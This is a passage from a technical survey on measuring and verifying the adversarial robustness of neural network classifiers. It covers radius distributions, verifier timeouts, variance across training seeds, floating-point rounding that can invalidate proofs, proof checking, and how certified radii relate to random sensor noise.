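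The experiments started with twelve conventionally trained, fully connected MNIST networks that often appear in verification research. Each network was tested on the images it classified correctly among the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, which gave 2,301 pairs of network and image. For each pair, a search over 200 ℓ∞ radii, from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002, looked for the largest radius that the verifier could prove safe, with a limit of one hour per query.

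Their search runs two queries at once, one at a smaller ε and one at a larger ε, whereas ordinary binary search runs one at a time. A proof of robustness at the larger ε makes the smaller query unnecessary, and an adversarial example at the smaller ε also answers the larger query. On the training images, this cut the average waiting time per image from 9,781 to 6,717 seconds, while processor time rose from 10,162 to 12,750 seconds. Only 61 of the 2,301 searches hit a timeout or memory error between the proven radius and the closest adversarial example.

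The robustness ranking of two networks again reversed as the perturbation size ε increased. At ε = 0.012, a value common in earlier work, a network called "net" was robust on all its correctly classified training images and another, "relu_4_1024", on 93% of its own. At ε = 0.04, the shares were 49% and 66%.

Fragility depends on the network as well as the image. Bosman and colleagues ranked the images by radius for each network and found that the average rank correlation between two networks was 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For "net" and "relu_4_1024" it was only 0.13 on test images, so knowing which images are fragile for one of them is of little help in predicting which are fragile for the other.

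### Where a log-normal distribution fits

A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows the normal bell curve. Most values are then moderate, with a long tail of large ones. Bosman and colleagues tested whether each network's radii were log-normal using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves. The test did not reject a log-normal distribution for 11 of the 12 networks. If the fit is good, a modest sample of radii is enough to estimate the rest of the distribution.

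However, a test on fewer than 100 radii can miss real departures from a log-normal distribution. When the researchers drew 400 other training images for five of the networks, the test no longer supported the log-normal. They attribute this to the test being too strict for large samples and for values on a grid, but the extra data may also have revealed small departures that the first test missed. The log-normal seems to be only a useful approximation for these networks.

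The log-normal distribution fits worse after adversarial training. Of ten fully connected networks trained adversarially on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (a set of German traffic signs), only three had test-image radii compatible with it: one CIFAR-10 network and two GTSRB networks with 256 neurons per layer. The test rejected it for all four MNIST networks. One traffic-sign architecture showed the opposite pattern, as the log-normal fit both adversarially trained versions but not the conventional one. Results for convolutional networks were mixed. Several CIFAR-10 networks passed, but the test had little power to reject the log-normal because it used radii for only about 20 test images per network.

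Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference in radius between training and test images for any of the twelve original networks, and suggest that training images are sufficient for measuring robustness. This goes a little too far, and test images are the safer choice. The average radius was lower on the test images for ten of the networks and equal for the other two. This could be chance, because all twelve networks were tested on the same selection of images. But another study by the same group, with about 1,000 images of each kind, found a significant difference for one of three networks.

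### How timeouts limit precision

The search was much less precise on harder networks. The table gives averages over correctly classified test images. The lower bound is the largest ε at which the verifier proved that no adversarial example exists, and the upper bound is the smallest ε at which it found one. The last column shows how often a timeout or memory error left a gap between the two bounds.

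| Network | Training | Lower bound | Upper bound | Images with such a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, relu_4_1024 | conventional | 0.073 | 0.076 | 19% |
| MNIST, relu_4_1024 | adversarial, single-step | 0.223 | 0.226 | 36% |
| MNIST, relu_4_1024 | adversarial, many steps | 0.290 | 0.293 | 31% |
| GTSRB, 256 neurons per layer | conventional | 0.008 | 0.013 | 25% |
| GTSRB, 256 neurons per layer | adversarial, many steps | 0.027 | 0.032 | 67% |
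| GTSRB, 1,024 neurons per layer | conventional | 0.007 | 0.017 | 63% |
| GTSRB, 1,024 neurons per layer | adversarial, many steps | 0.015 | 0.044 | 85% |

Adversarial training clearly increased the average radius in the first two architectures. In the third, the ranges overlap between 0.015 and 0.017, so the bounds alone do not prove an increase.

The verifier had even more trouble with CIFAR-10, where it failed to finish a single query for 19% to 62% of the test images, depending on the network. Bosman and colleagues left these networks out of their further analysis. Memory errors far outnumbered timeouts, and the graphics cards had only 11 GB of memory, so newer hardware would probably help.

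The averages also leave out misclassified images, which can make an inaccurate network look more resilient than it is. On MNIST, the average radius was 0.290 with many-step training and 0.223 with single-step training, but the many-step network classified only 77 of the 100 test images correctly, while the single-step network classified all 100 correctly. If misclassified images count as having a radius of zero, both averages are about 0.223.

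### Inputs with only a lower and an upper bound

Averaging only the images whose search finished can underestimate the average radius. Suppose five images have true radii of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.12. The search finds the first three exactly but times out on the other two, narrowing the fourth only to between 0.06 and 0.10 and the fifth to between 0.07 and 0.15. The first three radii average 0.033, while the true average of all five is 0.06.

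When every image is kept, the true average lies between 0.046, the average of the lower bounds, and 0.07, the average of the upper bounds. The median is exactly 0.05 because both unfinished images have radii above it, wherever those radii fall in their intervals. Using the midpoint of each interval would give an average of 0.058, which is close to the true average here, but a radius need not be near the middle of its interval.

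Dropping timeouts biases the average whenever they are more common at some radii than at others. In the example, dropping them removes the most robust images. This is plausible in practice because a larger region lets more ReLUs switch, which makes the proof harder, but on another network the unfinished images could be the fragile ones. The bias can also distort comparisons between networks. On one MNIST architecture, adversarial training increased the number of timed-out queries from 3 to 178 or 209, depending on the method, so dropping them would remove far more images from the adversarially trained versions than from the original.

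When verification of an image does not finish, Bosman and colleagues use the lower bound on its radius. The bound is a safe guarantee, but using it understates the average radius most for the networks that are hardest to verify. They also did not replace unsolved CIFAR-10 images with others that could be solved, because that would have biased the sample towards images that are easy to verify.

The true cumulative distribution of the radius lies between two curves, one plotted from the lower bounds and one from the upper bounds. If an image has no known adversarial example, the search gives no upper bound, but no ℓ∞ change can exceed 1 when pixels lie between 0 and 1. Standard methods for incomplete survival data are risky here because many assume that the point at which an observation breaks off is unrelated to the value being measured, and timeouts cluster near the radius itself.

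### Differences between classes

A network can be nearly equally accurate on every class and still have larger radii for some classes than for others. Bosman, Münz and colleagues (2024), in *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, measured the radii of 100 training and 100 test images of each digit on three of the MNIST networks. One of them, "net", correctly classified between 96.8% and 99.0% of the test images of each digit, but the test-image radii differed significantly between the two digits in 33 of the 45 possible pairs.

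The order of the classes also changed between networks, so one network can be more robust than another on one digit and less robust on a different one. A user who cares mainly about one class would not see this in an overall average.

Some mistakes are also worse than others, such as reading a 130 km/h sign as a stop sign rather than as 120 km/h. Bosman, Münz and colleagues therefore took images of the digit 9 and measured the distance to misclassification separately for each of the other digits. These distances, too, differed significantly between most target digits. The ordinary radius is the smallest of them, so it may reflect a harmless mistake when the dangerous one would require a much larger perturbation.

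### Summarising a network by one value

A full distribution is awkward to use when choosing among many networks, so Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues propose a quantile in *Robustness Margin*. The user picks a tolerable share of failures σ, such as 5%, and the robustness margin is the largest ε at which no more than that share of correctly classified inputs fails. Adversarial frequency is instead the share of fragile inputs at a fixed ε. They argue that practitioners are more used to setting an acceptable failure rate than a perturbation size.

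A confidence interval for a quantile also requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The number of sampled radii below the true 5% quantile follows a binomial distribution, so with 100 images the quantile lies between the second-smallest and the eleventh-smallest radius with at least 95% confidence. The method is unreliable for small samples. With 20 images, there is a 36% chance that none comes from the most fragile 5%, and the interval then misses the true value.

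Assuming that the radii follow a log-normal distribution reduces the number of radii needed for the estimate. In tests on three MNIST networks, about 100 radii were enough to identify the more robust network reliably, compared with at least 200 without the assumption. This saving may not carry over to adversarially trained networks, for which the log-normal assumption often fails.

The margin at 5% also doesn't show the reversal described above. By this measure "net" and "relu_4_1024" are equally robust, but Bosman, Münz and colleagues found robust accuracies of 40.4% and 71.9%, respectively, at ε = 0.04. The tie therefore matters only to someone who tolerates 5% failures and does not expect larger perturbations.

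The average radius can also be misleading. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a trivial smoothed classifier can have an arbitrarily large average. For example, a classifier that labels every image "cat" is correct on every cat, and no perturbation can change its output. They also match the best published average on CIFAR-10 using training strategies that include discarding hard images.

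### Networks that differ only in their random seed

Training starts from random weights and usually takes the images in random order. A number called the seed determines both. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, asked how much the seed alone changes certified robustness. They trained ten copies of a small residual network on MNIST and ten to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars. Training stopped once test accuracy reached 99.4% on MNIST or 84% on the Mars images. They then ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images per copy, for up to five minutes per image.

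The table shows some of the results. The last column is the correlation between a copy's certified share on the first 50 images and its share on the other 50.

| Data | ε | Mean certified | Standard deviation across copies | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.97 |
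| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.83 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.31 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.73 |

The gap between the best and worst MNIST copies reached 83 points, although the standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.057 points. Le and Cao compare this gap with the largest improvements reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, which range from 2 to 10 points. They say these papers give no confidence intervals, and they conclude that such improvements are unconvincing.

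The MNIST spread looks smaller when expressed as a radius. The ε being tested is on the steepest part of the curve, where the mean certified share falls by about 30 points for every 0.001 added to ε. A shift of roughly 0.001 in a copy's radii, about a seventh of the tested ε, could therefore change its certified share by one standard deviation.

Some of the spread may also come from the verifier, because an image that times out counts as not certified. Nearly half the images fail at 0.007 here, which is surprising because the twelve MNIST networks of Bosman and colleagues had average certified radii of 0.027 to 0.068 on test images. Many of these failures may be timeouts, though the different architecture or pixel scaling could also explain them.

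Another problem with the comparison to published improvements is that Le and Cao used ordinary training, whereas papers on certified robustness train or build their networks to be robust. Repeated runs of such training have often agreed closely. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) reports that allowing for two standard deviations, estimated from repeated runs of interval-based training, would not change its conclusions. For smoothed classifiers, *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) reports standard deviations over five seeds of at most 4% of the average certified radius. However, according to *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), interval-based training can vary widely with the initial weights, because the bounds are very loose at the start.

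The seed study is a good reason to measure the noise in those 11 papers, though it does not measure that noise itself. If single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.8, so a 3-point lead could easily be luck. With averages over five copies of each network, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 1.3, and the same lead is fairly convincing.

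Even when several copies are trained, the results can still depend on the settings chosen. Kaulen and colleagues compared certified-training methods across the whole trade-off between clean and certified accuracy, rather than at one setting each. SABR generally did best where clean accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees, so a comparison at a single setting could have favoured either method.

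None of this weakens a proof about a particular network, and a manufacturer may train ten copies and deploy the best. But reporting the score used to choose that copy may overstate its resilience. For ordinary accuracy, Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, found that lucky seeds kept their advantage on new images after short training but largely lost it after long training. In the seed study, the advantage carried over almost perfectly on MNIST but often weakly on the Mars images. Most of the Mars spreads are close to the 5 points that chance alone could produce with 100 images, so the top-scoring copy may be no better than the rest. Measuring the chosen copy again on fresh images removes this selection effect.

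## Numerical errors in verified radii

A verified radius usually applies to an ideal network that computes with real numbers. The implemented network keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after almost every operation, so its scores differ slightly from the ideal ones. Near the edge of the radius, where the worst-case margin is almost zero, a slight difference can change the decision. The verifier's own calculations are also subject to rounding errors.

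### How a correct proof can fail in practice

Many networks run on 32-bit floating-point numbers (float32), which hold 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. Each addition rounds its result to this precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Parallel processors split sums in different ways, so the same network can produce slightly different scores on different hardware or with a different software library.

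The differences are normally tiny, but a large constant inside the network can magnify them. Suppose the example network instead has h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + C) and class B scores 2·h1 + h2 − C, where C = 2²⁴ = 16,777,216. In exact arithmetic the two constants cancel wherever x1 + x2 is at least zero, and the ℓ∞ radius at (0, 0.5) is still 0.625. But above C, float32 can store only even whole numbers. The table shows the result at the input (0.6, 0.5), which is 0.6 from (0, 0.5), for a program that subtracts C before adding 2·h1.

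| Calculation of x1 + x2 + C | h2 | Score of B | Margin of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | C + 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Float32, x1 + x2 first | C + 2 | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| Float32, x1 + C first | C | 0.2 | 1.8 |

The order of two additions decides whether the program chooses A or B, at an input that a correct proof covers.

Solver tolerances cause a different error. Mixed-integer solvers accept small constraint violations and binary variables that are only nearly 0 or 1. Suppose a solver accepts 0.00001 as 0 and the big-M constant is 10,000. The constraint h ≤ b·M then lets an inactive ReLU output 0.1, and an active one can output 0.1 too much. In the original example network, this could add 0.3 to B's score and lower the computed radius from 0.625 to 0.55. With M = 1.9, the error in the radius would be only about 0.00001, which is another reason to keep M small. The computed radius can also be too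 large if the solver wrongly discards a branch that contains an adversarial example.

Image files store brightness in whole steps. If a network receives only such images, its radius may be larger than the computed one. But with ε = 8/255, an image exactly eight steps away is on the edge of the region, and rounding in the division by 255 can put it just outside. Setting ε to 8.5/255 keeps these images inside and adds no other whole-step images, but it makes the proof slightly harder.

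### False guarantees found by attack

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker could exploit these errors. They attacked MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' verifier, on two small, adversarially trained convolutional networks. They darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust, then had the verifier find the most dangerous input within the permitted distance. Finally, they made random changes of at most 0.0000002 per pixel, keeping those that lowered the margin, until the running network misclassified the image.

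Jia and Rinard tested 32 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 with five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an adversarial input where MIPVerify had ruled one out. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster but rounds less accurately, accounted for 32 of the 82. They had prepared each image to sit at the edge of what the verifier could prove, so these results don't give a failure rate for ordinary images.

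It was harder to get false guarantees from looser verifiers. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones, so it gave no false guarantees for those. Jia and Rinard did get a false guarantee from CROWN, using a network they designed for the purpose.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, asked whether looseness is generally enough protection against numerical errors. The certifier tested uses ℓ2 Lipschitz constants, does its own arithmetic exactly, and has a formal proof that its method is correct. Murray found false certificates for all three float32 image classifiers tested, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, Murray found none using an attack limited to whole-step pixel values.

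The result changed when Murray altered the MNIST network's weights to add a constant of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancel it in the output layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3, but the attack refuted 24 of those certificates. On a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, it refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. The danger seems slight for ordinary trained networks, but a buyer who relies on a verifier to vet someone else's network has reason to worry.

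In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász and colleagues planted backdoors triggered by the deployment environment. Murray describes these backdoors as responding to features such as the order of additions or the numerical precision, instead of to a particular input. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Some verification methods, including those based on interval arithmetic, correctly bound the exact output even though they compute with rounded numbers, but this guarantee did not extend to the rounded output of the deployed program.

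### Test cases with known answers

A false proof can go undetected in the annual verification competition, because the competition treats a network as robust if no tool finds a valid counterexample. Troxell and colleagues therefore built 225 test cases known to be robust by construction.

For 31 of them, they computed the exact radius by mixed-integer programming and set ε to between 0.5 and 0.9999 times that value. In most of the others, the network's design guarantees the answer. One design uses pairs of ReLUs whose inputs always sum to the same positive number, so at least one ReLU in each pair is active. A relaxation that treats the two separately allows both to be inactive, which can make the proof fail. Another design maps the whole permitted region to a single point, then adds a network of any size after it.

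The table shows how five verifiers did with a limit of ten minutes per case. NeuralSAT and nnenum are two further complete verifiers.

| Verifier | Proved robust | Wrongly reported non-robust | Undecided | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

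The paper's breakdown by type of network lists 105 proofs for nnenum instead of 102. The totals depend heavily on which networks each tool can read. Without the last column, NeuralSAT solved 88% of its cases, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT 86%, Marabou 73% and nnenum 69%. The tests ran on ordinary processors, which probably held back α,β-CROWN. On the 31 cases with exact radii, NeuralSAT solved 27, nnenum 24 and the other three 19 each.

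Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the wrong answers to numerical tolerances. Several verifiers reported networks as non-robust when ε was 0.999 times the exact radius. In the example network, that ε would be 0.624375, where class A still leads by at least 0.0025. A verifier that treats a lead that small as a tie will wrongly report the network as non-robust. This kind of error is easy to catch by running the network on the supposed counterexample.

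The known answers are slightly uncertain. The exact radii come from a solver with its own tolerances, which could matter at 0.9999 times the radius. Another 22 cases use polynomial networks, whose neurons raise a weighted sum to a power. For these, Troxell and colleagues searched numerically for a decision boundary inside the region, with 50 random starts, and kept the cases where they found none. This is strong evidence that the region contains no boundary, but not a proof.

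They found the more serious error with a separate set of networks, for which they set ε beyond the exact radius so that an adversarial example had to exist. A popular open-source verifier, which they do not name, reported some of these networks as robust. In a preliminary step, it used mixed-integer programming to check several ways the decision could change, such as a win for each rival class, but it returned only the last result. If class 3 could win but class 9, which was checked last, could not, the verifier reported the network as robust. The developers have since corrected this, and the verifier now reports a network as non-robust as soon as it finds one possible alternative, and as robust only after ruling out all of them.

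In a separate test on polynomial networks, Troxell and colleagues measured how much harder proofs become near the decision boundary by varying the gap between the permitted region and a known boundary point. With a five-minute limit, α,β-CROWN proved all five cases at a gap of 0.005, four at 0.001 and one at 0.0001. They also propose five measurements to explain timeouts more generally, including the smallest margin found by sampling, the looseness of interval bounds and the share of unstable ReLUs. In one MNIST benchmark, 16 of the 90 cases had far looser interval bounds than the rest, which suggests that tighter relaxations would help more there than a better search.

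### Proofs that allow for rounding

The most direct remedy is to include the rounding error in the proof. Murray does this by requiring, for each rival class, that

margin > L·ε + E,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the exact margin and E bounds the effect of rounding, both at the input itself and at every other input within ε. A larger L could not replace E. Rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the rounded program has no Lipschitz constant.

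The table shows the share of test inputs certified with and without the allowance for rounding. For the last column, Murray ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic to measure errors and neuron outputs for which the basic method must use worst-case bounds. HIGGS is a set of particle-physics measurements.

| Data | ℓ2 radius | No allowance | With allowance | With allowance and measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
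| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The loss is large only on CIFAR-10, where the inputs are very large compared with ε. A network with the same architecture lost 1.16 points on handwritten characters. Each check takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop, so the main drawback is the lost certificates. How many are lost depends on the number format. The allowance removed none with 64-bit numbers, but with 16-bit numbers the method certified no inputs.

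Tighter verification methods can lose more certified accuracy when they allow for rounding. GPUPoly, which propagates linear bounds on a graphics processor, certified and correctly classified 41.26% of the CIFAR-10 images without an allowance for float32 rounding, but only 3.00% with a partial one. Most leading verifiers make no allowance. Murray says that α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT and nnenum assume exact arithmetic, both in the network and in their own calculations. PyRAT accounts for rounding errors in its own calculations by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

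A proof that accounts for rounding still depends on assumptions about the deployed program. Murray's proof covers programs that round every operation to the nearest available number, but not hardware that fuses several operations into one or uses special low-precision circuits. Jia and Rinard recommend specifying which implementations a verifier's results cover. They also considered exact mixed-integer solvers but expected them to be too slow. Results from such a solver would apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic.

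One could instead analyse the network's actual code. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested general software verifiers on this task in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. One of their examples is SoftSign, an activation function that never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in float32. The approach accounts for such floating-point behaviour but is limited to small networks. Murray notes that the paper's benchmark stops at 170,000 parameters and that the tools solved few of its cases.

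Another option is to run the network entirely on integers. Integer addition doesn't round, so the order of the additions doesn't matter unless a number grows too large to store. In *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, Mistry, Saha and Biswas write the exact behaviour of such a network as a mixed-integer program. But the designer has to convert the network to integers first, and the radius then applies to the converted network, not the original.

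### Proofs that a second program can check

A verifier is too large and complicated for anyone to prove it free of bugs, but it can output a proof of each result for a much simpler program to check. If the network is not robust, a counterexample is sufficient proof. For a robust network, the proof lists the cases the verifier split the problem into and shows that none of them contains a counterexample.

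In the example network at ε = 0.6, when both ReLUs are active, class B requires 3·x1 − x2 ≥ 2, but the region allows only x1 ≤ 0.6 and −x2 ≤ 0.1. Adding three times the first limit to the second gives 3·x1 − x2 ≤ 1.9, a contradiction. The proof of this case consists of the weights 3 and 1, and checking it takes a few multiplications and additions. By the Farkas lemma, such weights exist whenever a set of linear constraints like these has no solution.

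*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes how Marabou was extended to produce such proofs. In its tests, the checker confirmed all but 77 of the individual cases, and those failures were probably due to numerical errors in Marabou. However, the checker itself used floating-point arithmetic. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) replaced that checker with one that uses exact arithmetic, and proved its mathematical core correct. The new checker is more reliable but slower.

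Marabou's proofs are also large, because it records many intermediate facts that turn out to be unnecessary. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, trace which facts each contradiction depends on and delete the rest. Their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average, depending on the benchmark, and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but it added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes how to save work by proving the result on a smaller, simplified network and producing the proof only once a verifier has found the network robust.

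A proof covering every step would have exposed the bug that Troxell and colleagues found, because it would have needed a contradiction for every rival class. But Marabou's original proofs left out preprocessing, the kind of step that contained the bug. Even a checked proof applies only to exact arithmetic, so it does not rule out rounding errors in the deployed network.

### Reporting a smaller radius

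The simplest precaution is to verify one radius and report a slightly smaller one, such as 0.09999 after a proof at 0.1. Jia and Rinard warn that this alone guarantees nothing, because the error in the radius can be much larger than the amount subtracted. The altered example network has an exact radius of 0.625, and subtracting 1% leaves about 0.619, but the program that adds x1 and x2 first already outputs class B at a distance of 0.6.

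Reducing a verified radius to allow for rounding is safe if the reduction is based on a bound on the rounding error. If rounding changes the margin by at most E anywhere in the region, the decision is safe at every ε where the exact worst-case margin is above E. For the original example network, that margin is 2.5 − 4ε when ε is between 0.5 and 0.625, so an error of up to 0.01 reduces the guaranteed radius from 0.625 to 0.6225. In the altered network, rounding h2 can change the margin by 1, which reduces the guaranteed radius to 0.25.

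Without such a bound, how much to deduct from the verified radius is a matter of judgement. Murray looked for false certificates at the usual radii and found none, which suggests that a small deduction is probably enough for an ordinary float32 network from a trusted source. No fixed percentage is safe for a network from an untrusted source, because whoever chose the weights could have made the rounding error as large as they needed.

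## What the radius says about reliability in use

Even a radius that allows for rounding describes only how a network responds to small input changes measured in one norm. The reliability of a system built on that network also depends on what disturbs its inputs, how often that happens, and whether the network classifies the undisturbed inputs correctly.

### The sensor contract

Cheng and colleagues describe such a bound as a contract, or "assume-guarantee interface", between the engineers who design the classifier and those who design the sensors. The classifier's designers assume that sensor error stays below the bound, and the sensors' designers guarantee it. Each group can then change its own part without re-examining the other's, and a safety case for an autonomous vehicle can combine their separate arguments.

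The contract works only if the sensor's tolerance and the network's bound use the same measure of error. Cheng and colleagues limit the sum of all the errors, whereas a sensor's data sheet usually gives a tolerance for each reading. For class 0 of their game network, which has 27 readings, the bound at α = 1.1 was 0.154. If every reading can be wrong at once, each may be off by at most 0.154/27, or about 0.006. The experiment used k = 2, so the tolerance that keeps the decision unchanged can be no larger than this.

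Dividing an ℓ1 bound among the readings also makes the tolerances smaller than necessary. In the example network at (0, 0.5), splitting the ℓ1 radius of 0.833 equally allows each input an error of 0.417, but the ℓ∞ radius shows that both inputs can safely be off by anything below 0.625. A designer who has a tolerance for each reading should compute the bound directly in ℓ∞.

The network-wide bound covers only inputs that the network classifies with a confidence ratio of at least α. This condition applies to the undisturbed input, which the system never receives, but the argument also works in reverse when k = 1. If the network assigns the disturbed reading to class m with a ratio of at least α, and the error is below Φ_m, then the network would also assign the undisturbed input to class m. In the example network with α = 2, this holds whenever A leads by at least 0.693 on the reading and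 the total error is below 0.231. A system can therefore check the ratio while it runs and switch to a fallback when it is too low.

For a classifier to be reliable, its label must also be correct, because a robustness guarantee applies to wrong decisions as well as right ones. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) call robustness measured against the true label "astuteness".

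Many sensors have no strict maximum error. If each of 27 readings independently exceeds its tolerance once in a thousand times, at least one will exceed it on about 2.7% of inputs, which the contract does not cover. Cheng and colleagues also note that a bound applies only to one fixed set of weights, though developers often retrain a network after deployment. They add that the bounds do not generally cover transformations such as scaling or rotation.

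### Random noise and worst-case noise

A linear classifier shows why random sensor noise does much less harm than an adversarial perturbation of the same size. Suppose the classifier has 784 inputs, each with weight w, and a margin m. Its ℓ∞ radius is then m/(784·w).

If independent noise changes each input by a random amount between −a and a, most of the changes cancel out. Each has a variance of a²/3, so their weighted sum has a standard deviation of w·a·√(784/3), or about 16.2·w·a. This equals the margin when a is about m/(16.2·w), which is 48 times the radius. At that level, the noise erases the margin in only about 16% of cases, and at ten times the radius, in fewer than one in a million.

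For n equal weights, this factor is √(3n), which is 9 for 27 sensor readings and 672 for an ImageNet classifier with 150,528 input values. It is much smaller if a few inputs have most of the weight, and about 1.7 if only one input matters, however many others there are. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) found the same square-root growth for linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights, which are unlikely to be concentrated on a few inputs.

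Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to networks whose decision boundaries are nearly flat. They measured how far an input must move in a random direction to change the decision. In d dimensions, a random direction usually has a component of only about 1/√d pointing straight at the boundary, so the input must move about √d times as far as in the worst direction.

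Fawzi and colleagues also studied partly random noise, where an attacker picks the worst perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. Restricting the attacker this way increases the distance by a factor of about √(d/m), which is only 10 when the subspace has 1% of the dimensions. On four image classifiers, the average measured distance was within 10% of this prediction for every subspace size they tabulated, from the full space down to 1% of the dimensions. Sensor faults with a fixed structure, such as stripes or an overlaid pattern, may therefore be much more dangerous than independent noise. In one demonstration, they changed an image's classification by adding barely visible copies of a few words to it.

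Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that the two kinds of robustness are nevertheless closely linked. Suppose a linear classifier misclassifies a share μ of the copies of an image made by adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The ℓ2 distance from the original to the nearest error is then σ times the normal quantile of 1 − μ, or about 0.23 when σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so noise of this strength typically has an ℓ2 length of 5.54. A 1% error rate under such noise therefore implies an adversarial example about 24 times closer to the original than the typical noisy copy is.

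On several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, this linear prediction was close for most test images. For one picture of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies with σ = 0.08 were classified as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But another attack reached a different class at 0.024, so a noise test can reveal one kind of error and miss a much closer one.

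Improving robustness to adversarial perturbations often improved robustness to noise, and vice versa. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training made the network more tolerant of noise, and training with noise moved the nearest known adversarial examples farther away. Several published defences that only obscured the gradients did not help with noise, so a noise test is an easy way to catch some false claims of robustness. But one adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small perturbations better without handling noise any better.

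The formula also converts an ℓ2 radius into an estimated failure rate. For the example network at (0, 0.5), with a radius of 0.791 and σ = 0.5, the estimate is that 5.7% of noisy copies will be classified as B. The true figure is higher, at about 7%, because the formula assumes a straight boundary and the actual boundary bends towards the input in places.

A certified radius alone proves much less about noise. It rules out a failure only when the noise is shorter than the radius, which almost never happens in high dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.01 has a typical ℓ2 length of 0.55, so almost all of it falls outside a certified radius of 0.5. Yet under the linear formula, the boundary would be at least 50 standard deviations away and there would be practically no failures.

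### Measuring the probability of failure

If nobody is choosing the perturbations, a small chance of failure may be acceptable. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) therefore measures the probability that a randomly drawn perturbation changes the decision. The user specifies the distribution, for example a uniform one over all perturbations up to size ε. This probability can differ greatly between two inputs with the same radius r*. Half the perturbations of size up to ε might cause an error for one input, and only a billionth for the other.

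Plain sampling is too slow for such rare events, since estimating a probability of one in a million takes many millions of samples. Webb and colleagues use multi-level splitting, which divides the problem into easier steps:

1. Draw random perturbations and compute the margin for each.
2. Keep a fixed share with the lowest margins, such as a tenth, and set the current level at the highest margin among them.
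3. Copy the survivors until the sample is back to its original size, then move each copy around at random, rejecting any move that takes its margin above the level.
4. Repeat until the level reaches zero, then multiply together the shares that survived each step.

If a tenth of the samples survive each round and the level reaches zero after six rounds, the estimated probability is 10⁻⁶. If no failures exist, the process would never end, so the method stops and reports zero once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum. Unlike a verifier's proof, this zero is a statistical estimate and does not rule out rare failures. Any failure the method finds is a real adversarial example.

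Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, define a probabilistic property for the whole network. If two inputs drawn from the distribution expected in use are at most δ apart, the distance between their outputs must be at most k times the distance between the inputs, with probability at least 1 − ε. They argue that requiring this of every nearby pair is too strict when nobody is attacking the system, because some pairs hardly ever occur.

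They propose checking the property by first finding a region that contains every possible violation, then sampling mainly inside it. They give no experimental results. The definition would be difficult to apply to images, because two independently drawn photographs are almost never within a small δ of each other. The permitted exceptions could also be concentrated in one rare but important situation, such as driving in snow.

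### Blur, weather, rotation and new images

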